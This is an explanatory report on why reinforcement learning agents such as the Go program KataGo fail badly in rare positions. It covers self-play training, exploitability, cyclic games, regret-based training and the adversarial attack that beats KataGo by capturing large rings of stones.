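# Unexpected failures of reinforcement learning agents in rarely visited situations

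## What it means for a learned agent to fail in situations it rarely meets

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and takes an action, which leads to a new situation. Now and then it receives a reward, a number that is high when things have gone as the designers want. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Over many attempts, training adjusts the policy so that actions that tended to bring more reward become more likely. Nobody has to show the agent the right action. In a board game, for example, the only reward may come at the end and depend on whether the agent won or lost.

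Reinforcement learning agents have beaten the best human players at several games, including Go. Some of these agents also fail badly in situations that an amateur would handle easily, and an opponent can repeat these failures at will. The best-studied case is KataGo, an open-source Go program that is normally far stronger than any human professional but loses to opponents that amateurs can beat. Researchers want to know whether to expect such failures from reinforcement learning, whether anyone can predict them, and how to tell a deep weakness from an isolated bug.

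A reinforcement learning agent largely produces its own training data, because the situations it meets depend on what it does, whereas a program that learns to label photographs uses a collection somebody else assembled. Suppose an agent learning its way around a building tries a corridor twice, gets no reward, and begins to avoid it. From then on it learns almost nothing about that corridor, including whether the first two attempts were just unlucky. An agent's *state distribution* is how often it meets each situation when it follows its own policy. Each change in the policy shifts this distribution, which supplies the data for the next change.

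Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that knowing the reward function helps outsiders predict what an ordinary reinforcement learning agent will do, because training favours highly rewarded courses of action. The reward function is presumably a much weaker guide in situations the agent has rarely met, where reward has had little chance to shape its behaviour.

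### Enough Go to follow the evidence

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 by 19 in the standard game. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a *group*, and an empty point next to a group is a *liberty*. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and each enemy stone placed next to it takes one away. When a group has no liberties left, the opponent captures it and removes all its stones. Good players count liberties all the time, because when two groups surround each other, the one that runs out of liberties first is usually captured.

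A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is alive, meaning it cannot be captured. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to take the last liberty, but a stone placed in either one would itself have no liberties. A group that cannot make two eyes, escape, or capture its way out is dead, even while its stones are still on the board, and strong players rarely play out the capture. Even a very large group can be dead, and so can a *cyclic group*, which forms a closed ring around other stones.

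The game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring that KataGo learned, each point a player occupies or surrounds is worth one point, and White receives a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. Human players agree on which stones are dead, but under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which were written for computers, every uncaptured stone stays on the board and counts. A program that passes too early can therefore lose territory that a human referee would have given it.

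To even out a difference in strength, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more *handicap stones* already on the board. Two stones is a large handicap at the top level. Lee Se-dol, the South Korean master who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016, has played AI programs since retiring and told Korea JoongAng Daily, in *Can't stop AI in Go*, that he still lost with two stones. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with two handicap stones, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The program had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours for the deciding game. He had said beforehand that he would avoid fighting and take solid territory, and he won that game by 11.5 points. The result is evidence of how far ahead KataGo is in ordinary good play, but the failures discussed below come from positions that such play hardly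 ever produces.

### How KataGo learns

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, did the same for chess and shogi. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes KataGo, which follows the AlphaZero method but uses roughly a fiftieth of the computation needed by Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a comparable program.

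KataGo uses a neural network that takes a board position as input and has two main branches. One, called the *policy network*, gives a probability for each possible next move. The other, the *value network*, estimates the chance of winning. Either could play passable Go by itself, but KataGo combines them in a tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of play through positions it has already examined, adds one new position at the end, evaluates it with the network, and uses the result to update its estimates for the earlier positions in the line. Each repetition of this process is called a playout, or *visit*, and the number of visits before each move is the usual measure of how hard the program is searching.

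At every branching point the search follows the move *c* with the highest score on this formula:

$$\text{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average value found so far beyond that move, *P(c)* is the probability the policy network gives it, and *N(c)* is the number of visits it has had. The first term steers the search towards moves that have turned out well, and the second towards moves that have a high probability under the policy network but few visits.

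Search corrects many of the policy network's mistakes, but the network also directs the search, so a move it rates as unlikely can go untried for a very long time. KataGo gives an untried move a provisional value below that of the current position, by up to 0.2 in Wu's settings. If a move deep in the tree has a probability of one in a thousand, and the favoured alternative keeps the value level, the formula implies that the search will first try the unlikely move after about 35,000 visits to that position.

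The program trains by *self-play*, playing games against copies of itself. For each recorded position, the policy network learns to match the share of visits the search gave each move, and the value network learns to predict the winner. Since the search usually picks better moves than the raw policy network, copying the search improves the network, which then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. In the 2019 run that Wu describes, KataGo ran a full search on only a quarter of its turns, with 600 visits and later 1,000, and recorded only those turns for policy training. It played the rest quickly to finish more games, because each game gives the value network only one result to learn from. It played 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. It drew its training positions from a moving window of the most recent ones, which held about 22 million by the end.

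Wu took steps to make the program try unexpected moves. During self-play, a quarter of each move's probability at the root of the search comes from random noise. He noticed that even a good move proposed by the noise might look bad at first evaluation, and the search would then drop it without examining it further. So he forced a minimum number of visits on any root move that had received at least one. For a move with a probability of 1% in a 600-visit search, the minimum is three or four. These methods widen what the agent sees, but they affect only the next move, and they still start from positions that the agent's own games reach.

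The amount of search KataGo needs to be superhuman affects how any result about it should be read. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the strongest KataGo network at the time of its experiments, which date mostly from 2022, plays like one of the hundred best players in Europe with no search and is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post about the same work, cites the paper's appendix and says the network becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. That network was trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), compared with about 500 for the 2019 run.

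### Superhuman on average

After Wang and colleagues published a way to beat this program, people began to ask whether "superhuman" was still the right word for it. Wu told Scientific American in 2024, for its article *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who worked on the attack and heads the non-profit research organisation FAR AI, said his team had started saying "typically superhuman".

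An agent's average-case performance is the sum of *d(s)q(s)* over all situations *s*, where *d(s)* is the state distribution, the share of time the agent spends in *s*, and *q(s)* is how well it does there. Its worst-case performance is the smallest value of *q(s)*, however small *d(s)* is. In a game, worst-case performance can also mean how well the agent does against the opponent best suited to beat it, from which game theorists derive a measure called exploitability.

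An agent can perform very well on average and still do terribly in a rare kind of situation. Wu has guessed that the kind of position in which KataGo went wrong arises naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. If it arose in one game in a thousand, a program that lost all of those games but won 99% of the others would still win 98.9% overall. In a test match of a thousand games it would lose about eleven, ten of them for ordinary reasons, and no one could tell from the score that the other loss had a different cause.

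The attack on KataGo is strong evidence that capability alone did not make the Go networks of 2022 robust, though it leaves open whether greater capability helps to some degree. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a plain-language account of the attack, some had assumed that sufficiently capable systems would outgrow such vulnerabilities. That assumption was reasonable for Go because the game is adversarial, so a program with a weakness should meet opponents, including copies of itself, that exploit it.

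Not every lost position is a serious failure. Wang and colleagues note that a program like KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play is unattainable in a game with around 10^172 possible positions. They also expected self-play to have already found and fixed the easy ones. The informative facts about a failure are how far the agent falls below its usual standard, how much effort the failure takes to find, and whether it is isolated.

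### Failure regions

A *failure region* is a set of situations, related by some shared feature, in which an agent performs far worse than its average. For example, a driver who learned in a warm city might go thirty years without an accident, then meet ice on a mountain pass one winter. She brakes as she always has, and the car slides. She would do no better on a frozen bridge or in a snowy car park. These places have little else in common, but they form a failure region because the tyres do not grip in any of them.

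A driver's thirty years without an accident are good evidence of how she handles the roads she drove on, but almost no evidence of how she handles ice. Ice that she rarely meets may still be common in Norway. Similarly, "rarely visited" describes an agent's own training, and the same situations may occur at quite different frequencies where it is deployed. Frequencies matter even less if someone else chooses the situations. A passenger who wanted the driver to crash could direct her to an icy mountain pass without being able to drive himself.

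The boundary of a region is partly a matter of judgement, because "far worse" has no agreed threshold and almost any two failures share some feature. The definition is useful when one can build a new situation with the shared feature and predict that the agent will probably fail in it.

### Two senses of "open-ended"

Self-play belongs to a wider family of methods called open-ended. Here, *open-ended reinforcement learning* loosely means training in which self-play or a task generator keeps producing new situations for the agent, with no fixed dataset and no final task. One might hope that such training would eventually cover every situation.

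There is also a strict sense. Sheth and colleagues say that no single definition captures the whole idea, and adopt the one that Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) put forward in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. On this definition a system is open-ended, for a given observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting the artefact produced at time *T* after studying everything up to time *t*. The system is novel if, for any stopping point *t* and any later artefact *T*, there is a still later artefact *T′* with a higher expected error:

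$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if studying for longer always helps, so that for *t* < *t′* < *T*:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A television showing random static does not produce novelty, because the static gets no harder to predict once the observer has learned that it is uniform noise. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it does produce novelty, but the system is not learnable because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

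Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, treating the successive policies it produced in training as its artefacts. Its moves surprised professionals, and those who studied them improved. The researchers still call AlphaGo narrow because everything it discovers is about Go. They also accept that a system may be open-ended for only a limited time. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, produced little that was new after about a month.

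By the same reasoning, KataGo's training would also count as open-ended. Sheth and colleagues accept the definition but describe open-ended systems as having no explicit objective, which fits KataGo poorly because winning at Go is an explicit objective. For this report, a gap in the definition matters more. Novelty requires that surprising things keep appearing, but not that every kind of thing appears, so a system could satisfy both conditions for years without ever producing a particular sort of position.

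### Telling a systemic weakness from a bug

Scientific American later asked whether the first attacks on KataGo were a freak result or a sign of something fundamentally wrong with the program. In this section, an *isolated bug* is a failure with a narrow cause that one local change removes for good. A *systemic weakness* is caused by how the agent was trained or built, so it affects many inputs, recurs in similar systems and comes back in new forms after a patch. Research on Go programs has no standard technical definition of either term, so the tests below are working ones, and each is a matter of degree.

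1. Does one cause produce failures across many inputs?
2. Do separately trained systems share it?
3. Does it survive more search or more training?
4. Does it return after a patch?

Testing an agent on many inputs distinguishes a region of failures from a single failure that someone has memorised. People have sometimes beaten Go programs by finding a game that the program lost and replaying its key moves, which may show only one bad line of play. The evidence for a common cause is much stronger if the failure persists when the surrounding position changes and disappears when only the suspected feature changes.

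A weakness shared by several systems can help locate its cause, but less so when the systems are similar. The project site *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong programs with KataGo's best-known weakness, and argues that a shared property is a more likely explanation than five unrelated flaws. However, all of them used the same broad type of neural network. The weakness might therefore come from the network type, the self-play training, or both, and finding out which requires further experiments.

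Unlimited search would in principle remove any weakness, because the program would examine every continuation. A sensible test is whether the failure remains at a realistic search budget. Results at a handful of visits and at ten million are therefore different findings, even for the same network. Similarly, a network that improves with more ordinary training may just not have finished learning, but one that improves only when its developers train it on the problem positions has been patched.

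Patches are easy to misjudge. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that defending against any fixed attack was "quick and easy", and a developer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the problem was a bug that had been fixed. The proper test is an *adaptive attack*, one trained afresh against the patched system. If the system survives, that still proves only that this particular attacker found no weakness with the computation it had.

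The tests can disagree. A ladder in Go is a chase in which one player keeps reducing a fleeing group to its last liberty, driving it diagonally across the board, and a single stone on the far side can decide whether the chase succeeds. Misreading ladders was once a widespread weakness of neural-network Go programs, as one of the researchers behind the KataGo attack recalled in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The weakness was therefore shared, and it covered a great many positions. But KataGo's developer gave the network an extra input marking the stones that a ladder can capture, and by 2023 ladders no longer won games consistently against the top programs. As far as anyone has shown, a local change fixed a weakness that had a general cause.

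## Why training on its own experience can leave an agent weak somewhere

Training adjusts a network to reduce a single number, its average error over the situations in its training data. For Go programs in the AlphaZero family, the error on one position *s* is roughly

$$\ell(s) = (z-v)^2 - \sum_c w(c)\,\log P(c)$$

Here *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the value network's prediction of it, *w(c)* is the share of search visits that move *c* received, and *P(c)* is the probability the policy network gave that move. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use this loss with a small penalty on large network weights. The average weights each position by the state distribution *d(s)*. If *R* is a failure region and *p* is the probability that a training position falls inside it, the average splits in two:

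$$L = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell(s) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{elsewhere}} + p\,L_R$$

If a region makes up a fraction *p* of the training data, it adds only *p* times its average error to the average loss. Suppose *p* is 0.001, and some change to the network would cut the error inside the region by 0.5 while raising it everywhere else by 0.001. The change would repair a disastrous weakness while barely affecting ordinary play, but it would raise the average loss by about 0.0005, so training would discourage it.

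The effect on results is just as lopsided. The program imagined earlier wins 99% of its games outside the region and loses the one in a thousand that enters it, so the weakness lowers its win rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Against an opponent who can steer 95% of games into the region, the same network wins about 5%.

Methods that adjust the policy directly have the same weighting. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) gives the standard result that the direction of each policy update is a sum over states, weighted in proportion to how often the current policy visits each one, so a state it never visits contributes nothing.

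Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, work out what poor coverage costs. They define a distribution mismatch coefficient,

$$D_\infty = \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

where *d\*(s)* is the share of time an optimal agent would spend in state *s*, and *μ(s)* is how often training starts there. If optimal play spends 1% of its time in a state where training starts once in a million attempts, the coefficient is at least 10,000. For several common methods, their bound on the number of training steps grows with its square. They also prove that methods using only the plain gradient cannot escape some such dependence, even when they know the gradient exactly. A more elaborate method, natural policy gradient, does escape it when the agent has a separate setting for every state and action. No such table could hold the positions of Go, and in the bound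 that Agarwal and colleagues give for policies that must approximate, the coefficient returns as a multiplier on whatever error the policy cannot remove.

Training thus does little to fix weaknesses in rare situations, but rarity alone doesn't make an agent weak there. Almost every Go position after the opening is new to KataGo, and it plays most of them superbly because what it learned elsewhere carries over. For an agent to be weak in a rare situation, common situations must also fail to teach the skill it needs there, or teach a shortcut that doesn't work there.

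*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) provides some direct evidence that rarity matters. The study trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on four board games. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of a position fell roughly in inverse proportion to its rank, so the thousandth most common position turned up about a thousandth as often as the most common. When the Connect Four agents' value estimates were compared with a perfect solver's answers, the error grew steadily as positions became rarer, even though the rarer positions were easier, in that the solver needed far less time for them. However, the networks were small and simple, and rare positions in Connect Four tend to come late in the game, so rare and common positions differ in more than frequency. A chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, which Neumann and Gros cite, better isolates the effect of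 frequency. Networks that learned from annotated human games solved more puzzles when every position in the data counted equally than when positions appeared at their natural frequencies.

### What an adversary's wins measure

Game theorists measure worst-case performance by exploitability. Let *u(π, σ)* be the average score of agent *π* against opponent *σ*, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let *v\** be the score that perfect play guarantees. Then

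$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)$$

The opponent that achieves the minimum is a *best response*. Nobody can compute one for Go, but no adversary can do better than a best response, so the agent's shortfall against any actual adversary is a lower bound on its exploitability. For example, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 72% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, even when KataGo used ten million visits of search per move. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees an average score of 0.5. KataGo scored 0.28, so its exploitability was at least 0.22 out of a maximum of 0.5.

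The gain an attacker achieves is only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, and that bound can be loose. Timbers and colleagues freeze the agent under test and train a second one, with search, to beat it. They tested this method on games small enough for the true exploitability to be known. In Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, their adversary achieved 93% of the possible gain against an agent trained by a standard reinforcement learning method. In a larger simplified poker game, it achieved only 69% against a program that called every bet. If an attacker can miss nearly a third of the possible gain against such a crude opponent, a failed attack on a strong program is weak evidence that the program is safe.

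A strong opponent can expose less of an agent's weakness than an adversary trained to exploit it. Timbers and colleagues found that the same Leduc poker agent lost 0.72 units a game to a near-perfect program and about 2.2 to the adversary. The near-perfect program gained from the mistakes the agent happened to make, but its play was not aimed at provoking more of them.

Exploitability is also a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest measuring how much training an adversary needs before it wins. This is more informative for Go programs, because almost any imperfect program must be highly exploitable by an opponent who knows everything about it.

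### When self-play should work

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. In *fictitious play*, a form of self-play that George Brown introduced in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the whole record of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in such games.

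A player's average strategy can be close to equilibrium while their current strategy is easy to beat. Yuanhao Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives an example from rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Both players choose rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on, with each run two moves longer than the last. After 900 rounds, each has played 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors, which is close to equilibrium, but is about to play rock 61 times in a row. An opponent who could respond only to the average would gain about 0.02 points a round, while one who knew the current strategy would play paper and win all 61 rounds.

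KataGo differs from fictitious play at every step. Its network improves gradually and never computes a best response. It plays against its current self and learns from a window of recent positions, so old opponents drop out of the record. Its developers then release a recent network, which corresponds to the player's current run of rocks. *GARIP* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how much this can matter. After 5,000 steps of rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play had an exploitability of 0.02, summed over both players, while plain self-play by gradient ascent had 1.999 out of a maximum of 2. Several methods that keep the agent near a reference strategy brought the current strategy itself close to equilibrium, so the problem is with naive self-play, not with every way of learning from one's own games.

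Even the idealised version can converge very slowly. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct a family of games in which the remaining gap after *t* rounds shrinks only as *t*^(−1/*k*), for any whole number *k* from 2 upwards. The game for *k* = 8 has only 76 moves per player, yet halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. They built these games to be slow, so Go may not resemble them, but the games rule out a general guarantee of reasonably quick convergence. Guarantees for more modern methods have a similar drawback. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that a suitably regularised policy gradient comes within any chosen distance of equilibrium, but the time this takes grows as a power of the number of states, and Go has around 10^172 states.

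### Going round in circles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that ordinary self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor is better overall. This is true in a *transitive* game, where every agent has a single rating and the higher-rated one wins, but false in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which an agent's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by losses to others.

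The disc game is a simple example of a cyclic game. Each agent is a point on a disc, and it beats agents up to half a turn away in one direction and loses to those in the other. An agent trained by self-play can keep moving round the disc, beating its predecessor each time, until it is back where it started. A plot of its results against recent versions of itself would show uninterrupted progress.

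An opponent can look worthless when it is judged against an incomplete set of others. Someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that rock is worthless, because they don't know that it beats scissors. The adversaries that beat the Go program KataGo would also look worthless in any normal tournament, since they lose to amateurs.

An agent can lose a skill without any cycle in the game. Suppose KataGo learned at some stage to punish a certain bad plan. Its copies would stop trying the plan, games featuring it would pass out of the training window, and later updates could then erode the skill. Worse, the training data may reinforce an error. If both copies wrongly believe a large group is safe, the attacker may never try to capture it, and the defender may go on to win. The value network then learns from that result that the group was safe. In ordinary positions, playing the game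 out corrects a bad evaluation, but here it may not, because both players share the mistake.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, give a reason to expect cycles to matter less for a program as strong as KataGo. They propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. Beginners' strategies beat each other in many different cycles, while strong strategies differ mainly in strength, so the top narrows towards perfect play.

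Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle is very wide by showing that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their proof, each player uses the stones on its own half of the board to spell out an identity number. Both players then look up the pair of numbers in a table that determines the winner, and the loser resigns. They acknowledge that nobody would play like this. The narrowing near the top is a hypothesis, which they tested by sampling about 1,000 agents for each of several games.

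The sample is a poor test of KataGo's position. It consisted mostly of standard search programs with different strengths and random seeds, none of them trained to exploit a particular opponent. The Go agents played on a 3×3 board, where a closed ring of stones can surround only one point. A narrow top can also still contain an occasional cycle, and an attacker needs only one. Wang and colleagues found a cycle in which KataGo beats human players, human players beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The spinning top may still be a good description of Go, but if so, KataGo in 2022 was further from the tip than its results against humans suggested.

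### What search can guarantee

Unlimited search would in principle remove any weakness, because the bonus for an ignored move keeps growing until the search tries it. Go games under KataGo's rules are finite, so the search would eventually reach the ends of games, and the actual results would outweigh the network's estimates.

When the search budget is limited, the network's outputs determine where the search looks and what it concludes. Suppose the network rates a doomed group as safe until the capture is one or two moves away, and the capture takes 20 moves. A search that had to try three options at each move would face about 3.5 billion sequences. KataGo normally needs far fewer because the network directs it to the good ones. In a failure region, the network directs it to the wrong ones, and most lines end before the capture, with an evaluation that repeats the original mistake. The number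 of search visits that makes a program superhuman in ordinary games may therefore be far too few in such a region.

### Training on situations chosen for regret

If the state distribution is the problem, an obvious remedy is to change it. Developers can generate extra training situations, though random variety is inefficient because most random situations are either easy or hopeless. Many researchers therefore choose situations by *regret*, the difference between the best achievable result and the agent's own:

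$$\text{Regret}(\pi,s) = V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose a perfect player would win only 10% of the time from some position, and the agent also wins 10%. The agent usually loses, but its regret is zero and there is nothing to learn. From another position, a perfect player would win 95% of the time and the agent wins 5%. The regret is 0.9, so a generator that searches for high regret will produce this position repeatedly, however rarely it arises in ordinary play. The small factor *p* in the training loss then no longer keeps the agent from correcting its mistake.

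*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applies this idea to two-player games with a method named MAESTRO. MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of environments in which the learning agent showed high regret against that opponent. It draws on these pairs to train the agent. Pairing matters because the hardest combination may not include the environment or the opponent that is hardest on average. As the agent improved, the training environments grew more complex, with denser walls in a laser-tag game and sharper turns in a car-racing game.

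The usual guarantee for such methods treats training as a game between the generator, which seeks to maximise regret, and the agent, which seeks to minimise it. If the two reach equilibrium, the agent's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret:

$$\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi'} \max_{s\in S} \text{Regret}(\pi',s)$$

This is a worst-case guarantee, which ordinary training cannot provide, and it depends on strong assumptions. The set *S* contains only situations the generator can produce. Both sides must reach equilibrium, which is no easier here than in self-play. Even then, the smallest possible worst case may be bad if the network cannot represent a policy that does well everywhere.

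For Go, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that regret can be measured. Regret compares an agent's result with the result of perfect play, which nobody knows, so practical methods substitute the best result that some available agent achieves. Samvelyan does this with a set of reference policies when testing football-playing agents. If every available Go program misjudges the same position, none of them will do better than the agent, and the estimated regret will be close to zero. The generator would then miss this shared weakness, which is the kind that matters most.

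### Unknown unknowns

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, think the problem goes deeper than the choice of training distribution. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where we cannot. Lehman and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning deals only with risk. In its standard mathematical model, an agent maximises expected reward in a fixed environment, and the model usually assumes that the agent will later work in that same environment. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions, for instance by training across a whole family of tasks, but somebody still has to specify the family, which leaves out whatever nobody thought of.

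They also argue that there is no theoretical reason to expect a neural network to fill the gap sensibly. In one of their examples, an agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by shape meets a new species whose features fall among those of mushrooms it knows. The network will interpolate and may well recommend eating it, when the sensible response to an unfamiliar mushroom is to leave it alone. They contrast this with biological evolution, which has no model of risk but produces many different ways of living and eliminates those that fail. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks and thrived.

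Go is a useful test of the argument because it is a closed world. The rules never change, KataGo's simulator implements them perfectly, and every position in which KataGo has lost to an adversary was one it could have reached in training. The only new element was an opponent that steered games toward those positions. KataGo's failures therefore show that an agent can fail badly even when its formal model is exactly right. They don't support the claim that agents break when the world departs from that model. The paper's passing remark that rare catastrophic events may be "swamped in gradient updates by more mundane data" is more relevant, and it is the weighted-loss argument again.

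The comparison with evolution is less persuasive than it seems, because we hear about species that survived, such as zebra mussels, while nobody records those that arrived in a ballast tank and died. The robustness evolution produces also belongs largely to lineages and ecosystems, and many individuals die in the process. A company that deploys one driving policy in 100,000 cars gains little from the fact that a different policy would have coped. Lehman and colleagues argue more convincingly that the cars in such a fleet fail together, which makes a rare error more serious than its frequency in training suggests.

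### The case for expecting robustness

People had good reason to expect self-play to produce robust agents, because it is itself adversarial and the opponent improves as fast as the agent does. Wang and colleagues note that training image classifiers against deliberately misleading pictures makes them somewhat more robust but takes a lot of computation. Self-play looks like a version of this training that needs no extra computation, and it surely removes many of the simpler weaknesses.

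A copy of the agent is a poor adversary in situations the agent misjudges, because it shares the agent's error and so undervalues the attack that would win. A dedicated adversary starts with different weights and learns from the results of its games against the frozen victim. It can also use moves that would lose to any other opponent, whereas a self-play agent that adopted them would soon lose to its next version.

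Scale is the other reason for optimism. In the Connect Four experiments of Neumann and Gros, larger networks came closer to the solver's values. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that scaling has been extraordinarily powerful and that the failures of current models are "a moving target". Progress on the ARC puzzles supports their caution. They had listed these puzzles, which require inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, among the tasks that had long defeated language models. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version of the test, and later models have improved greatly on it. This is strong evidence that larger and better-trained systems can handle problems unlike those they have practised. But the scores are averages over puzzles chosen in advance, so they don't measure how a model would perform against an adversary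 who studied it before choosing the puzzles.

Larger networks can even be weaker in some situations. Neumann and Gros found that in Checkers and Oware, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Many games in both converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions that matter little to the result are among the most frequent in the training data. The largest networks evaluated these late positions better than smaller networks did, but they evaluated the more important early positions worse.

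## What years of ordinary play revealed and what they missed

Human users of an agent may not share its mistakes, as a copy of it would, and many people have used KataGo since its release in 2019. Professionals study with it, amateurs review their games with it, and volunteers donate computing time to its training. One might expect some of these people to run into a serious weakness if the program had one.

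### The weaknesses that players knew about

Players and developers found several weaknesses in Go programs. Wang and colleagues list them in an appendix based largely on conversations with Wu, KataGo's developer.

Ladders were the most familiar weakness of Go programs. Each step leaves both players with only one sensible move, so even a beginner can follow a ladder to the end, but it can run for dozens of moves. Programs misread ladders most often early in training and with little search, and some still do with thousands of visits per move. KataGo gets extra input about ladders from hand-written code.

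Programs also occasionally failed to detect that a player could capture a very large group on this move or the next. The known cases came from slightly unusual positions that an intermediate player would have judged correctly. KataGo fixed this in a similar way, using ordinary code to count the liberties and pass the counts to the network.

The Flying Dagger, an opening sequence named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, needed a different remedy. It starts a long and very complicated fight in a corner, and in some variations a program falls behind if it misses a strange-looking move at a critical moment. No short piece of code can pick the right moves, so KataGo's developers added a large collection of variations to its training. Other programs were still playing some of these variations badly in 2023.

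In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the diagonally opposite side of the board. Programs don't usually train for this, but games are long enough that they often play a good move that also happens to break the symmetry. If no such move comes up, the copier can win. Wang and colleagues mention no fix for mirror Go and don't consider it a consistent weakness.

Each of the three fixes relied on somebody already knowing what the program was getting wrong. Developers still work this way. In *go lives*, an August 2026 interview, the Go teacher Nate Morse told the game designer Frank Lantz that people report KataGo's errors to an online chat group, where developers welcome them as training material. Most are misjudgements of very complicated fights over whether a group of stones lives or dies.

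### The weakness that use did not reveal

For about three years, nobody knew of a consistent way to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues found one in late 2022 by training an adversary, which won by capturing large rings of KataGo's stones. They argue that this weakness differed from earlier ones because it persisted even with a lot of search, reliably decided the game, and did not depend on an exact sequence of moves.

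The researchers had not known about the weakness before their adversary found it. They also write that nobody knew it could be exploited consistently, so someone may have seen a program misjudge a ring without thinking it important. In hindsight, people seem to have come close to finding the weakness when they saw programs miscount the liberties of very large groups, since those errors also involved big groups in unusual positions that were about to be captured. But it would have taken some imagination to get from those occasional mistakes to a plan for winning almost every game.

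Large rings are rare in ordinary play, though small ones, such as the stones around a single eye, appear all the time and cause no trouble. Wu estimates that fewer than one game in a thousand has a large ring that is not already safe for some other reason. He says that a notable case comes up in top professional Go only every few years, and that commentators usually treat it as news.

Wu found some support for his estimate when he changed KataGo's training. He started a few tenths of a percent of the games from positions that already contained rings, and within two months the network's evaluations of such positions had changed dramatically. He inferred that rings must previously have appeared in a much smaller share of games, or the network would have learned about them already. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. Wu had chosen many of the positions by hand to show the same group with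 different numbers of liberties, and a network probably learns more from such examples than from the same number of rings that arise by accident.

Even so, one game in a thousand adds up to a lot of games. KataGo's 2019 training run had 4.2 million, so a rate of 0.1% would have produced 4,200 with a large ring. If a fraction *p* of games contains one, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* games is

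$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one game in 1,000 contains a ring, someone who watches 3,000 games has a 95% chance of seeing one. If only one game in 100,000 does, it takes about 300,000 games for the same chance. Users worldwide have surely played and reviewed more than that, so rarity alone probably doesn't explain why they missed the weakness.

Finding the weakness also takes more than seeing a ring. The ring has to belong to the program and be open to capture, and the opponent has to notice this when the program does not. Someone then has to look at the lost game and suspect that it was more than an upset. That player would still need to work out how to make another ring appear, and the adversary's method involves playing Go badly.

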